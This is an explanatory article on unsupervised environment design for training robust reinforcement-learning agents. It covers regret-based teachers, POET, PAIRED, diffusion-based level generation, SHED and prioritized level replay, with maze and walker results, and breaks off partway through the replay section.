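# Unsupervised environment design for training robust agents

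## What is unsupervised environment design?

Unsupervised environment design (UED) is a family of methods for training agents in simulation. A designer supplies a simulator with adjustable settings, and a program looks for settings under which the agent fails although success is possible, then trains the agent there. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) named and formally defined the approach. The aim is to train robust agents, which still work in environments their designers did not foresee.

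This is useful because an agent that seems to have mastered a task can still have weaknesses. The developers of TiZero, an agent for simulated eleven-a-side football, reported that it had mastered the game. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes a program called MADRID that systematically searches for TiZero's weaknesses. MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells according to the ball's location and repeatedly alters stored starting positions. For each cell, it keeps the positions in which TiZero falls furthest short of various reference players. The search found a variety of situations in which TiZero's tactics were poor.

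The obvious next step is to train the agent on that collection, but this may fix only the failures it contains. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, note that policies trained on a finite set of environments often overfit, meaning that they fit those environments and transfer badly to others. One example comes from Procgen, a benchmark of 16 video games whose levels are generated by a program. The standard protocol trains an agent on 200 levels of a game (500 in the hard mode) and tests it on new ones. Scores drop significantly on the new levels in all 16 games, according to Jiang (2023), in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*. A list of failures also becomes outdated, because it describes the agent before retraining. UED methods therefore continue the search while the agent trains.

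### Levels and the underspecified environment

The agents learn by reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes its surroundings and acts, and the environment changes and returns a numerical reward. The agent's policy, written π, is the rule that turns observations into actions, in practice a neural network. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards over an episode, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A value function gives a policy's expected return from a given state, and many agents learn to estimate it alongside the policy. Under partial observability, the agent sees only part of the state. For example, a robot in a maze sees only the nearest walls and has to remember the rest.

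The usual formal model of such a task is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It lists the actions A, the observations O, the states S, a transition function T that gives the probabilities of the next state, an observation function I, a reward function R and the discount factor γ. Dennis and colleagues add one item, a set Θ of free parameters, and call the result an underspecified POMDP (UPOMDP):

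M = ⟨A, O, Θ, S, T, I, R, γ⟩, with T : S × A × Θ → Δ(S)

The second expression means that the probabilities of the next state now depend on a parameter setting θ as well as on the state and the action. Until someone picks θ there is nothing to run. Fixing θ produces a level, one fully specified environment. In a maze, θ gives the positions of the walls, the start and the goal. The level space is the set of all levels that the free parameters can produce. (The general definition also lets θ change at every time step, so that it can stand for extra forces pushing on a robot as it moves.)

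The method is called "unsupervised" because the designer specifies which levels are possible, but not how often each should appear or which ones are useful to learn from. Jiang contrasts this with older automatic curricula, which assume a known target distribution of tasks. The search is still limited to levels that Θ can describe, so if Θ has no setting for doors, the search won't find a failure that involves a door.

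The teacher chooses θ, and the student is the agent being trained. Mathematically, the teacher is a function Λ that takes the student's current policy and returns a distribution over levels. The student starts with a random policy. The teacher proposes levels, the student plays them and updates its policy, and the teacher uses the record of play to choose the next batch. This repeats until the policy stops changing or the computing budget runs out. The experimenters then test the student on levels held out from training. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) describes student and teacher as coupled, because the curriculum determines what the student experiences and the student's behaviour determines what information goes into the next curriculum. The student's learning problem therefore keeps changing, partly because of what the student has already learned.

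### Three rules for choosing levels

Write U(π, θ) for the expected return of policy π on level θ. The regret of π on θ is the best return that any policy could get there minus the return that π gets:

Regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of U(π′, θ) − U(π, θ)

Dennis and colleagues compare three teachers and match each with an older rule from decision theory.

| Teacher | Levels proposed for policy π | Rule in decision theory |
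|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | every θ in Θ equally likely | insufficient reason |
| Minimax | the θ that minimises U(π, θ) | maximin |
| Maximum regret | the θ that maximises Regret(π, θ) | minimax regret |

These are rules for decisions under ignorance, where the chooser knows what could happen but has no probabilities for it. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, traces the first to Laplace, who in 1774 proposed treating all possibilities as equally likely. Abraham Wald's maximin rule picks the option whose worst outcome is best. Leonard Savage's 1951 rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, and Sinn (1980) credits Niehans with the same idea in 1948. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, compared such criteria by the axioms they satisfy.

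Jiang gives the example of an ice-cream vendor who must order stock before knowing the weather. A medium order earns the most on average over cold, warm and hot days ($400) and has the best worst case ($200), so it is the best choice under both Laplace's and Wald's rules. The large order is best under Savage's rule because it falls at most $200 short of the best choice for the day, while the medium order falls $250 short on a hot day. The student faces the same problem, with policies instead of orders and levels instead of weather.

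Three example levels illustrate the teacher's role. Level A is a maze whose goal is walled off. Level B is an open room with a visible goal. Level C is a long maze where even a perfect agent loses some reward for the time it takes.

| Level | Best possible return | Student's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: unreachable goal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: open room | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| C: long maze | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

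A minimax teacher picks A because its return of 0 is the lowest of the three. The student learns nothing there, since every policy scores the same. Domain randomisation picks each level a third of the time, so two thirds of the training goes to the impossible maze and the room the student has nearly mastered. A maximum-regret teacher picks C. If the student's return on C then rises to 0.75, the regret there falls to 0.05 and the teacher switches to B.

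The minimax failure is easy to reproduce. Dennis and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged hopper against an adversary that pushed on its joints. They first capped the adversary's force at a tenth of the hopper's strength, then raised the cap to the hopper's full strength over 300 rounds of training. After that, the minimax adversary could make the task unsolvable, and the hopper's reward stayed near zero for the rest of the run.

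The choice of rule also affects which policy counts as best, even when every level is solvable. In one of Dennis and colleagues' examples, a cautious policy scores 75 on each of five levels, while each of five rivals scores 100 on four levels and 0 on the other. Averaging over levels ranks the rivals higher, at 80 against 75. Minimax regret ranks the cautious policy first because its largest regret is 25, against 100 for the others. Maximin gives a poor ranking in a different case, placing a policy that scores 0 on both of two levels above one that scores 100 and −1. Choosing a teacher therefore amounts to choosing a standard for what a good policy is. The paper proves that, in finite environments, a wide class of rankings of deterministic policies can each be reproduced exactly by maximising expected return under some teacher. The ranking must always put one policy above another when its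 worst result beats the other's best, and must treat equal certain results as equal.

Each rule has a weakness that carries over from decision theory. Laplace's rule treats possibilities as equally likely, so its result depends on how one divides them up. Gustafsson gives a small case in which splitting one possibility into two identical halves reverses the result. The same problem arises with mazes, where drawing the number of walls evenly from 0 to 60 and then scattering them produces many nearly empty rooms, whereas flipping a coin for each tile produces almost none. Minimax and maximum regret avoid this problem because duplicating a level doesn't change the worst case. But regret depends on which policies are available for comparison, and adding a new one can change how two old ones rank.

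*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes that exact regret is intractable in complex environments because computing it requires the optimal policy, which the teacher doesn't have. Working methods therefore estimate regret, and how well the teacher does depends a good deal on the estimate. PAIRED, the algorithm that Dennis and colleagues introduced along with UED, trains a second agent for comparison, while later methods mostly rely on the student's own value estimates and past returns. Exact regret remains the ideal objective in recent work. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) still writes the task as a two-player game, min over π of max over θ of Regret(π, θ), with guarantees that apply if the game reaches equilibrium.

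### The two standard test beds

Most of the evidence about these methods comes from two small simulated worlds, which Liu and Chen were still using in 2026.

The first is a set of mazes built on MiniGrid, a library of simple grid worlds. Each maze is a 15 × 15 grid with a border of walls, leaving 169 tiles to fill. The student sees the 5 × 5 patch in front of it and the direction it faces, and it can turn left or right or move forward. Reaching the goal at step M of a possible T earns a reward of 1 − 0.9 × M/T, and failing to reach it earns nothing. In Dennis and colleagues' version, the teacher places the student, then the goal, then up to 50 walls, though later experiments often allow up to 60. Fifty walls alone can be arranged in more than 10⁴⁰ ways, too many to check. For testing, researchers use mazes that random placement would almost never produce, such as a spiral labyrinth, a building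 of sixteen rooms, and a branching maze whose dead ends force the student to backtrack.

The second is BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot that crosses an obstacle course seen from the side. It receives 24 numbers from its range sensors, joints and foot contacts, but not its position on the course, and it controls four motors. Jiang describes the terrain with eight parameters, which are the lower and upper limits for stump height, stair height and pit width, plus the number of steps and the roughness of the ground. A random seed fixes the details of each course.

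Agents now do much better in mazes than on walker terrains. Liu and Chen trained agents by four methods and tested them on 1,000 random mazes. Agents trained with domain randomisation solved 95.0 per cent, and those trained with Liu and Chen's own method, which moves an agent on to harder levels once it masters easier ones, solved 99.4 per cent. On 1,000 random walker terrains, agents trained by the same four methods solved between 1 and 11 per cent.

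Both figures need careful interpretation. Two of the methods solved almost 98 per cent of the random mazes but averaged only about 80 per cent on ten hand-built ones, so a high score on random levels can hide failures on unusual ones. For the walker, nobody knows how many of the unsolved terrains any policy could cross. A pit of the maximum width may be too wide for the robot's legs, in which case the regret is zero and no training will help. In a maze, a shortest-path search quickly shows whether a solution exists.

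### Removing a failure and moving it

If the student in the three-level example trains on the long maze C until it does well there, it may do so by learning to follow walls. That habit helps in a maze but hurts in an open room like B, where its return might drop from 0.9 to 0.2. The student would then fail on a level it used to solve, and its largest regret would rise from 0.7 to 0.8.

B is now a relocated failure, meaning a level that the agent solved before further training but fails afterward. A residual failure is any solvable level that the trained agent still fails, whether or not it ever solved it. A maximum-regret teacher will return to B if it scores B again, but otherwise the failure can go undetected.

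An average score doesn't show whether an agent has started failing levels it used to solve. Suppose that its solve rate on 1,000 solvable levels rises from 95 to 97 per cent, so that it fails 30 levels instead of 50. It may have learned to solve 20 more levels and lost none, or learned to solve 45 and lost the ability to solve 25 others. Telling these cases apart requires comparing results on the same levels before and after training. The difference matters to anyone about to deploy the agent, because in the second case it now fails 25 levels that it passed when last tested.

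## How does POET evolve environments and agents together?

An agent that trains on new environments may get worse at old ones. POET avoids this by pairing each environment with its own agent, which trains only there. It makes new environments by altering ones that their agents can already handle. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) introduced the method in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, a year before UED was named.

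POET grew out of *Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (Brant and Stanley, 2017), which evolved mazes alongside the neural networks that had to solve them. A network could reproduce if it solved at least one maze, and a maze could reproduce if at least one network solved it. Under these two rules alone, the mazes grew more complex and the networks continued to solve them. Wang and colleagues saw two weaknesses in this method. Once a network had solved a maze, nothing pushed it to solve the maze better. The method also excluded any maze that no current network could solve, even if one of them could have learned it with a little training. POET therefore trains each agent in its own environment and admits environments that no agent has solved yet if they seem learnable.

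### The main loop

In the BipedalWalker experiments, the list starts with one pair, consisting of flat ground and a neural network with random weights. Each environment consists of numbers for the walker's terrain parameters, such as stump height and gap width, plus a stored random seed, so it is a single level, the same course every time. The program then repeats these steps, some of them only at set intervals:

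1. It selects as parents the environments whose own agents score at least 200, which usually means that the agent gets to the far end.
2. It makes up to 512 children by copying randomly chosen parents, moving some of the numbers up or down a notch (0.4 for gap width, 0.2 for stump height) and drawing a new seed. Each child starts with a copy of its parent's agent.
3. It runs that agent on the child course and discards the child if the score is below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy).
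4. It ranks the remaining children by novelty, meaning the average distance between a child's numbers and those of the five most similar environments, past or present. Starting with the most novel, it tries all the current agents on the child, keeps the best one, and repeats the test from step 3 before admitting the pair.
5. It trains every agent separately in its own environment. The training method, evolution strategies (ES), tries 512 random variations of the network's weights and shifts the weights towards the variations that scored well.
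6. It tries every agent in every other environment, both as it is and after one step of training there. If a visitor beats the resident agent, a copy of the visitor takes over. This is a transfer.
7. When the list exceeds its maximum length, it removes the oldest pairs.

(The paper's description of the walker experiments differs on step 4: when too many children passed the test, those with the lowest scores went in first.)

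The range from 50 to 300 does part of what regret does in later methods by screening out courses where the agent falls at once and courses it already crosses with ease. An immediate fall scores below the range because falling costs 100 points. But a score within the range doesn't guarantee that a course is solvable. The walker earns reward for moving forward, so it could score 60 on a course whose last gap no policy can cross. That course would then stay in the list until it became the oldest.

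### Results on the walker courses

Wang and colleagues count a course as solved when the agent reaches the end with a score of at least 230. They first tested whether the same training method could solve POET's courses without POET, by training new agents directly on five courses that POET had created and solved, with five attempts per course. The best scores were 17.9 on wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground, 13.6 on high stumps, 24.0 on steep stairs and 19.2 on a mixed course. The agents had learned to walk up to the first serious obstacle and stand still, which avoids the penalty for falling.

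A tougher comparison used a hand-made curriculum, which began with flat ground and raised the obstacle settings step by step towards a chosen target, moving on whenever the agent scored 200. The targets came from three POET runs, each of which took about ten days on 256 processor cores. Wang and colleagues graded the courses by how many of three conditions they met: stumps up to at least 2.4, gaps up to at least 6.0 and roughness of at least 4.5. The corresponding values in the standard "hardcore" version of BipedalWalker are 2.0, 3.0 and 1.0. Courses that met one condition were "challenging", those that met two were "very challenging", and those that met all three were "extremely challenging". After creating a course, POET needed on average 638 iterations to solve it if it was challenging, 1,180 if it was very challenging and 2,178 if it was extremely challenging.

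The curriculum had five attempts at each of 18 target environments. It often solved those graded challenging but failed on the two harder grades, and it stopped further from the target as the difficulty increased.

These comparisons favour POET in two ways. First, all the targets were courses that POET had already solved, so POET could not fail the test, while the other methods had to solve courses chosen for them. Wang and colleagues say that POET can't guarantee to reach a particular target chosen in advance. Second, the curriculum received as many training steps as POET had spent on the target and its ancestors, but that count leaves out the rest of the population, which supplied the candidates for transfer. The results do show that hard courses can be learned even when direct training on them gets nowhere, so an agent's failure after long training doesn't prove that a level is impossible.

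### Stepping stones and transfer

Wang and colleagues attribute POET's success to stepping stones, which are skills that help with a later problem in ways nobody could have predicted. In one run, the agent on flat ground learned to shuffle forward in a crouch. At iteration 400, POET created a child of the flat environment with small stumps, where a copy of the crouching agent kept stumbling until it learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, this upright agent was transferred back to the flat ground and replaced the crouching one. After 3,000 more iterations of training it scored 349, while the original agent, given the same training without the transfer, scored 309 and still crouched.

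In each of the three runs, POET tried transferring agents between environments about 19,000 times, and in about half of those cases the transferred agent replaced the environment's current one. Wang and colleagues then repeated the three runs without transfers, and none of them solved an extremely challenging course.

Transfer also mattered in later versions of POET. *Transfer Dynamics in Emergent Evolutionary Curricula* (Dharna, Hoover and colleagues, 2022) adapted POET to simple video games and grouped the levels by similarity. Transfers between dissimilar levels were rare but crucial to the system's success. *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-Ended Learning* (Nasir, Beukman and colleagues, 2022) let the agents' networks grow during the run. Versions with no transfer or random transfer did so poorly that the researchers stopped them early, though they had the resources for only two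 runs of each version.

### What Enhanced POET changed

The original POET measures novelty by comparing hand-picked numbers such as gap width, so a new kind of task needs a new measure. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced this with a measure based on how agents perform. The program runs all current and past agents in an environment and clips their scores at both ends, so that all failing agents count alike and so do all competent ones. It then converts the scores into ranks between −0.5 and 0.5. Two environments are far apart if the agents rank differently in them. For example, an agent that walks with one leg raised wastes energy and comes last on flat ground, but it may come first among high stumps. On the original courses, the new measure led to the same variety and difficulty as the hand-made one, but required 82 per cent more computation.

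This allowed a much richer description of the terrain. In Enhanced POET, a small neural network takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. Mutations add nodes and connections to this network, so the landscapes become more intricate as the run goes on. A short list of obstacle sizes would offer no obvious way to compare such landscapes.

Wang and colleagues also made transfers harder. To replace an environment's current agent, an agent from another environment now has to beat the best of the current agent's last five scores, both before and after a step of training. The share of successful replacements fell from 50 to 22 per cent, yet POET solved equally hard courses with about 80 per cent of the computation. Many of the transfers in the original experiments probably resulted from lucky scores.

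The third addition is a measure of progress, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved (ANNECS). An environment counts if it was neither too easy nor too hard for all the agents so far and if some agent later solved it. In the original POET, the count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations, as the supply of new obstacle combinations ran out. In Enhanced POET, the count was still rising at 60,000 iterations, though a little more slowly after 30,000. A 60,000-iteration run took 12 days on 750 cores.

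As before, Wang and colleagues tried to solve POET's courses by other means. They chose 15 courses from the early, middle and late parts of five runs. They used ES and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They trained agents either directly on the target course or on a curriculum that started with flat ground and raised it to the target's full height in steps of 2 per cent. These methods solved early courses but failed on the late ones.

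Zhou and Vanschoren (2022), in *Open-Ended Learning Strategies for Learning Complex Locomotion Skills*, applied Enhanced POET to a six-legged robot on three-dimensional terrain, where the robot also learned to walk. Its scores compared well with those of standard algorithms, but the comparison is only rough because the standard algorithms trained on simpler terrain.

### Many specialists instead of one robust agent

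A rising ANNECS count means that the collection of agents can do more, but not that any one agent has become more robust. Wang and colleagues tested this by taking 80 agents from one Enhanced POET run, each paired with its own course, and trying every agent on all 80 courses. Every agent solved its own course. Most did badly on courses created much later, which are harder, but they also had limited success on courses created before their own. No agent could solve most of the 80.

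Each new agent starts as a copy of an older one, so some of these failures may well be on courses that its ancestors could solve. The test can't confirm this because it doesn't record what those ancestors could solve. If agents did lose skills this way, POET as a whole still has those skills as long as it has the older agents, so the loss matters only to someone who wants to use a single agent.

Nasir and colleagues found a milder form of specialisation. When they ran 80 agents on 80 courses in the same way, agents from late in the run did much better on unfamiliar courses than early agents did. Their best version solved 90 per cent of 60 courses generated by other versions. Their standard for success was laxer, a score of 200 instead of 230.

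Having many specialists also means choosing among them. This is easy during training, because POET can run every agent on a course and keep the best, but a robot facing an unfamiliar slope can't test every controller first. Work on language models gives an idea of how much performance can be lost this way. In *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*, Dai, Meinardus and colleagues (2026) evolved groups of specialised models together with the tasks that test them. In one model family, a group of eight beat a single larger model by 8.8 per cent when a question counted as solved if any member got it right, but did 2.2 per cent worse when the group had to settle on one answer. *COvolve* (2026) instead mixes old and new policies, because the newest policy forgets earlier environments. It sets the policies' probabilities so that the mixture performs well on the worst environment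 seen so far.

POET is also limited by its hand-set thresholds, since 50, 200 and 300 make sense only for this walker and its reward. In the video games that Dharna and colleagues used, an agent could score well by killing monsters without finishing the level, and some levels were impossible. They had to replace the score range with a test that counts a level as too easy if an agent acting at random can win and too hard if a planning program can't. Enhanced POET still needs the range, and its novelty measure adds two clipping limits. The choice of thresholds can matter a great deal. In *How The Strictness Of The Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016) found that evolution stagnated completely when a minimal criterion of this kind was extremely strict and also when they removed it.

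Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* that POET's policies shouldn't be expected to be robust across the whole range of levels, since each may overfit to the one it trained on. Their method, ACCEL, also mutates levels, but it uses estimated regret instead of the score range and trains a single agent. They acknowledge that POET's specialists may learn to solve courses that a generalist can't.

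Jeff Clune, one of POET's creators, describes it in *AI-GAs* (2019) as a way to create many overlapping curricula and "an ever-expanding set of skills". By that standard, 80 agents that each master a different course are a success, since robustness was never POET's main purpose. Wang and colleagues left generality for later work, and suggested in 2019 that POET could score an agent on several environments at once.

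## How does PAIRED find failures that can be fixed?

PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design) uses a second agent to find levels worth training on. If the second agent solves a level and the student doesn't, the level must be solvable, so more training may fix the student's failure. POET instead chooses new courses by comparing scores with limits that someone set by hand.

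Dennis and colleagues train three neural networks together. The protagonist is the student. The antagonist is a second agent with the same observations, actions and kind of network. The adversary is the teacher, which builds the levels and earns reward when the antagonist does better than the student, so it is allied with the antagonist.

### One round of training

In the maze world, a round goes as follows:

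1. The teacher starts with an empty grid and a list of random numbers, which allows it to build a different maze each time. It places the student, the goal and the walls one at a time, in 52 steps.
2. The student and the antagonist separately play the finished maze several times.
3. The program estimates the student's regret as the antagonist's best return minus the student's average return.
4. The teacher receives this estimate as its reward. Reinforcement learning then makes it more likely to repeat the placements that led to high rewards.
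5. The student and the antagonist each learn from their own episodes.

Using the antagonist's best return makes the estimate less noisy, and a single success is enough to show that a maze is solvable.

Step 5 has two versions. In the original algorithm, the antagonist's reward is the estimated regret and the student's reward is the negative of that. Dennis and colleagues also tried giving both agents the ordinary reward for reaching the goal, and the agents learned to solve more complex mazes that way, probably because each agent's regret-based reward depends partly on the other's luck, which it can't see or control. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) describes PAIRED with ordinary rewards for both agents, so only the teacher maximises regret.

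### Why impossible levels earn nothing

Take the usual maze reward of 1 − 0.9 × M/T, with a limit of T = 250 steps. The teacher's reward for five example mazes would then be:

| Maze | Antagonist's best return | Student's average return | Teacher's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open room that both agents cross in 10 steps | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Short detour that only the antagonist solves, in 25 steps | 0.91 | 0 | 0.91 |
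| Long maze that only the antagonist solves, in 150 steps | 0.46 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Solvable maze that neither agent solves | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The teacher gets no reward for walling off the goal because both agents fail. It gets twice as much reward for the short detour as for the long maze because the antagonist gets more reward for a quick solution. The teacher therefore does best with the easiest maze that the antagonist solves and the student fails. Once the student learns the detour, the teacher no longer gets a reward for that maze and has to find a harder one. This preference for easy levels depends on the bonus for speed. If agents always got a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, the teacher would get the same reward for the detour and the long maze.

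The last row of the table shows a weakness of the method. The student's true regret on that maze is above zero, but the estimate is zero, as it is for the impossible maze. PAIRED can therefore miss any failure that both agents share. A conference reviewer of Dennis and colleagues' paper raised a related objection, that there is little reason to expect the antagonist to be better than the student. The estimate can be negative when the student does better, and in the best maze runs the program replaced negative values with zero.

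The paper's guarantee that the student learns a minimax-regret policy assumes that the game reaches equilibrium and that the teacher and antagonist coordinate perfectly. Without that coordination, PAIRED minimises regret only relative to what the antagonist can do, as *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021) points out.

Dennis and colleagues tried two ways of strengthening the antagonist, but both did worse than ordinary PAIRED on difficult test mazes. In one version, whichever of the two agents was doing better served as the antagonist. In the other, the antagonist was the best agent from a larger population. Both versions still beat minimax training and domain randomisation. The researchers suspect that coordination broke down because the teacher no longer had a fixed partner.

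### The first experiments

During training, PAIRED's mazes started with few walls and short paths to the goal, then gradually became more complex. Its students learned to solve mazes with longer paths than students trained by domain randomisation or a minimax teacher could. The minimax teacher was the same level-building network without the antagonist. Adding a population of minimax teachers and students, as a rough stand-in for POET, made little difference.

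Dennis and colleagues then tested the students on mazes designed by people. PAIRED's students solved Labyrinth in 40 per cent of trials and Maze in 18 per cent. Minimax students solved them in 10 per cent and 0 per cent, and students trained with domain randomisation solved neither. Each figure comes from five training runs with ten trials each, so 18 per cent is nine successes, and one good run could account for most of them. The researchers had also used a different maze and a different labyrinth to choose the training settings, which probably made success on the test mazes more likely.

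In the hopper experiment, PAIRED's adversary applied the same forces to the student and the antagonist. Unlike the minimax adversary, it earned no reward for making the task impossible, so the task remained feasible. PAIRED's hoppers performed better when the researchers changed their mass and the friction of the ground.

Later work didn't reproduce PAIRED's advantage over random levels. Chung, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Environment Design via Regret-Guided Diffusion Models*, trained agents for 250 million steps and tested them on 12 mazes. PAIRED's solve rate was 8 per cent lower than that of domain randomisation. On six walker terrains, PAIRED had the lowest return of any method on every terrain but the easiest.

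### Why the teacher is hard to train

The teacher makes 52 placements in a maze before it receives a single number as its reward. It then has to work out which placements mattered, a difficulty called the credit assignment problem. Which placements matter also keeps changing, because the teacher receives a lower reward for the same maze once the student has learned it.

A small change in how the teacher builds mazes can stop it from learning. Dennis and colleagues tried a version that chose what to put on each tile of the grid in turn. Students then learned to solve mazes with an average path of about 2 steps, compared with about 15 in the usual version. This is probably because an untrained teacher that builds mazes tile by tile makes mostly impossible ones. The agents can't learn from these mazes, and the teacher earns zero for each one, so its rewards don't distinguish better mazes from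 worse ones. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* describes a newer approach that builds the level as the student explores it, which gives the teacher more frequent rewards.

*Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) identified two further problems. First, the teacher often settled on a narrow range of designs too early, and its mazes became emptier as training went on. Second, the student could fall behind the antagonist and never catch up. This happened in a car-racing game where the teacher draws a track by placing 12 points. The antagonist could easily drive round simple circular tracks, which showed that the student's failure on them could be fixed, but after 5 million steps of training the student still couldn't do it. Those tracks continued to earn the teacher reward, so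 it had no incentive to draw harder ones.

### Attempts to stabilise PAIRED

Mediratta and colleagues tried several changes to PAIRED. An entropy bonus rewards the teacher and both agents for keeping their choices varied. Behaviour cloning trains the student to imitate the antagonist's actions, so it can learn a solution it hasn't found itself. In the two-way version, the antagonist also imitates the student.

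They tested the racing agents on 20 tracks modelled on Formula 1 circuits. They tested the maze agents on 12 mazes, after training them in mazes with either 25 walls or a random number up to 60. For comparison, the last row of the table gives the results of ACCEL and a version of prioritized level replay (PLR), both of which replay stored levels instead of training a teacher.

| Method | Racing, mean return | Trained with 25 walls, % solved | Trained with 0–60 walls, % solved |
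|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 26 | 24 | 21 |
| With entropy bonus | 498 | 45 | 52 |
| With one-way cloning | 129 | 18 | 49 |
| With two-way cloning | 220 | 18 | 11 |
| With bonus and one-way cloning | 386 | 59 | 47 |
| With bonus and two-way cloning | 641 | 39 | 45 |
| Replay method | 531 (PLR) | 64 (PLR) | 61 (ACCEL) |

The entropy bonus helped in all three settings, but the effect of cloning was much less predictable. Two-way cloning with the bonus gave the best racing result in the table, but two-way cloning alone halved PAIRED's solve rate in the last column. Cloning may hurt performance because it makes the two agents more alike, so they are more likely to share failures, for which the teacher gets no reward. A different combination worked best in each column, so anyone using PAIRED in a new environment would probably have to search for good settings again.

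Two agents with nearly the same average score can also fail on quite different mazes. After training with 0–60 walls, the version with only the bonus and the version with only one-way cloning each solved about half the mazes overall. The bonus version solved a building of sixteen rooms in 42 per cent of trials and a variant with fewer doors in 57 per cent, while the cloning version solved them in 91 and 25 per cent. With only five runs per version and standard errors of up to 23 points, some of this difference is surely due to chance.

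Mediratta and colleagues also replaced the trained teacher with random editing of levels, as in ACCEL, but kept the antagonist to estimate regret. This version solved 50 per cent of the mazes. ACCEL, which scores levels by errors in the student's own value estimates, solved 61 per cent. They took this as a sign that ACCEL's score selects better training levels than comparing the student with the antagonist does.

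### Generating levels with a diffusion model

ADD, introduced by Chung and colleagues, uses a diffusion model instead of a teacher trained by reinforcement learning, and it has no antagonist. A diffusion model is a network that turns random noise into a finished example through many small corrections. The researchers first train it on 10 million random mazes so that it can produce a wide variety. Once the student starts training, ADD nudges each correction towards mazes with higher estimated regret.

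This requires an estimate that shows how regret would change if the maze changed slightly. A second network, the critic, therefore predicts the range of returns that the student would get on a given level. The estimated regret is the average of the best predicted returns minus the average of all of them. ADD then aims to generate levels with probability

Λ(θ) ∝ exp(ω × Regret(π, θ))

where ω controls how strongly it favours high regret. If ω is 5, for example, a level with regret 0.9 should appear about seven times as often as one with regret 0.5. Easier levels still appear, which prevents the narrowing seen in PAIRED.

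ADD solved 85 per cent of trials on the 12 test mazes, compared with about 72 per cent for ACCEL. Without regret guidance, the diffusion model did about as well as domain randomisation, at 63 per cent. But ACCEL spends many of its steps evaluating levels without training on them. When Chung and colleagues halved ADD's steps to give both methods the same number of policy updates, the two methods tied. ADD also takes longer to run. In *TRACED*, Cho, Im and colleagues (2025) measured about 45 hours for 20,000 updates in mazes, against 27 for ACCEL and 12 for domain randomisation.

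ADD compares the student with its own best results, so it can miss fixable failures, much as PAIRED can. If the critic correctly predicts that the student will always fail a level, the best and average returns are both zero, so the estimated regret is zero too. The estimate also lags behind the student, because the critic learns from episodes played before the latest policy update.

### Giving the teacher a picture of the student

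PAIRED's teacher sees the maze it is building but gets no direct information about what the student can already do. *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (Li, Tio and Varakantham, 2026) presents SHED, a method that gives the teacher this information. Before each choice, the teacher receives the student's scores on a fixed set of 10 or 15 evaluation levels. It then picks the settings for a new level, the student trains on that level, and the program tests the student again on the same set.

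SHED's teacher earns reward for the student's progress, with a penalty for uneven progress:

R = Σ (p′ᵢ − pᵢ) − η × cv

Here pᵢ and p′ᵢ are the scores on evaluation level i before and after training, cv is the standard deviation of the changes divided by their mean, and η sets the size of the penalty. With two evaluation levels, gains of 0.1 on both give a total of 0.2 and no penalty. A gain of 0.5 on one and a loss of 0.3 on the other give the same total, but cv is then about 5.7. The penalty therefore directly discourages the teacher from relocating failures, but only those that show up on the evaluation levels.

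Every choice the teacher makes requires a stretch of student training. SHED reduces the amount of real training needed by using a diffusion model to predict how the student's scores will change after training on a given level. The teacher learns from these predictions as well as from real students. Li and colleagues checked the model's accuracy mainly on data from another neural network that stood in for a student, so it is unclear how well the model predicts real learning.

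Each new student could train on only 50 levels, in tests on a lunar lander, the walker and small mazes. In all three, SHED's students did better on unseen levels than those trained by PAIRED, ACCEL or domain randomisation. But SHED's teacher first needed about 2,500 levels' worth of practice with earlier students, so the method makes more sense for someone who plans to train many students than for someone who needs only one.

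SHED also avoids the large design spaces that cause serious problems for PAIRED. Its teacher chooses a few broad features of a maze, such as its size and the number of turns, and ChatGPT draws the maze. The theory behind the evaluation set assumes that a small change to a level changes the student's score only slightly. That is plausible for the lander's gravity or wind, but in a maze, moving one wall can close the only route to the goal. Li and colleagues acknowledge that random generation may work better than their teacher when a level has many parameters.

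## How do PLR and ACCEL replay and edit hard levels?

Prioritized level replay (PLR) draws levels at random, scores each one based on the student's performance on it, and returns to the high-scoring levels for more training. ACCEL also makes new levels by slightly altering high-scoring ones. Neither method has to train a teacher to build levels, a step that causes problems for PAIRED. Methods that replay levels still tend to beat methods with trained teachers, according to *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*.

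### Replaying random levels

Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, designed PLR for simulators like Procgen's, which turn a seed number into a level. PLR can't control what a seed produces, but it can load the same seed again. Each episode has three steps:

1. The program decides at random whether to try a new level or replay an old one.
2. The student plays the level and learns from the episode.
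3. The program gives the level a new score and records when the student played it.

When the program replays, it picks level i with probability

P(i) = (1 − ρ) × (1/rankᵢ)^(1/β) / Σⱼ (1/rankⱼ)^(1/β) + ρ × (c − Cᵢ) / Σⱼ (c − Cⱼ)

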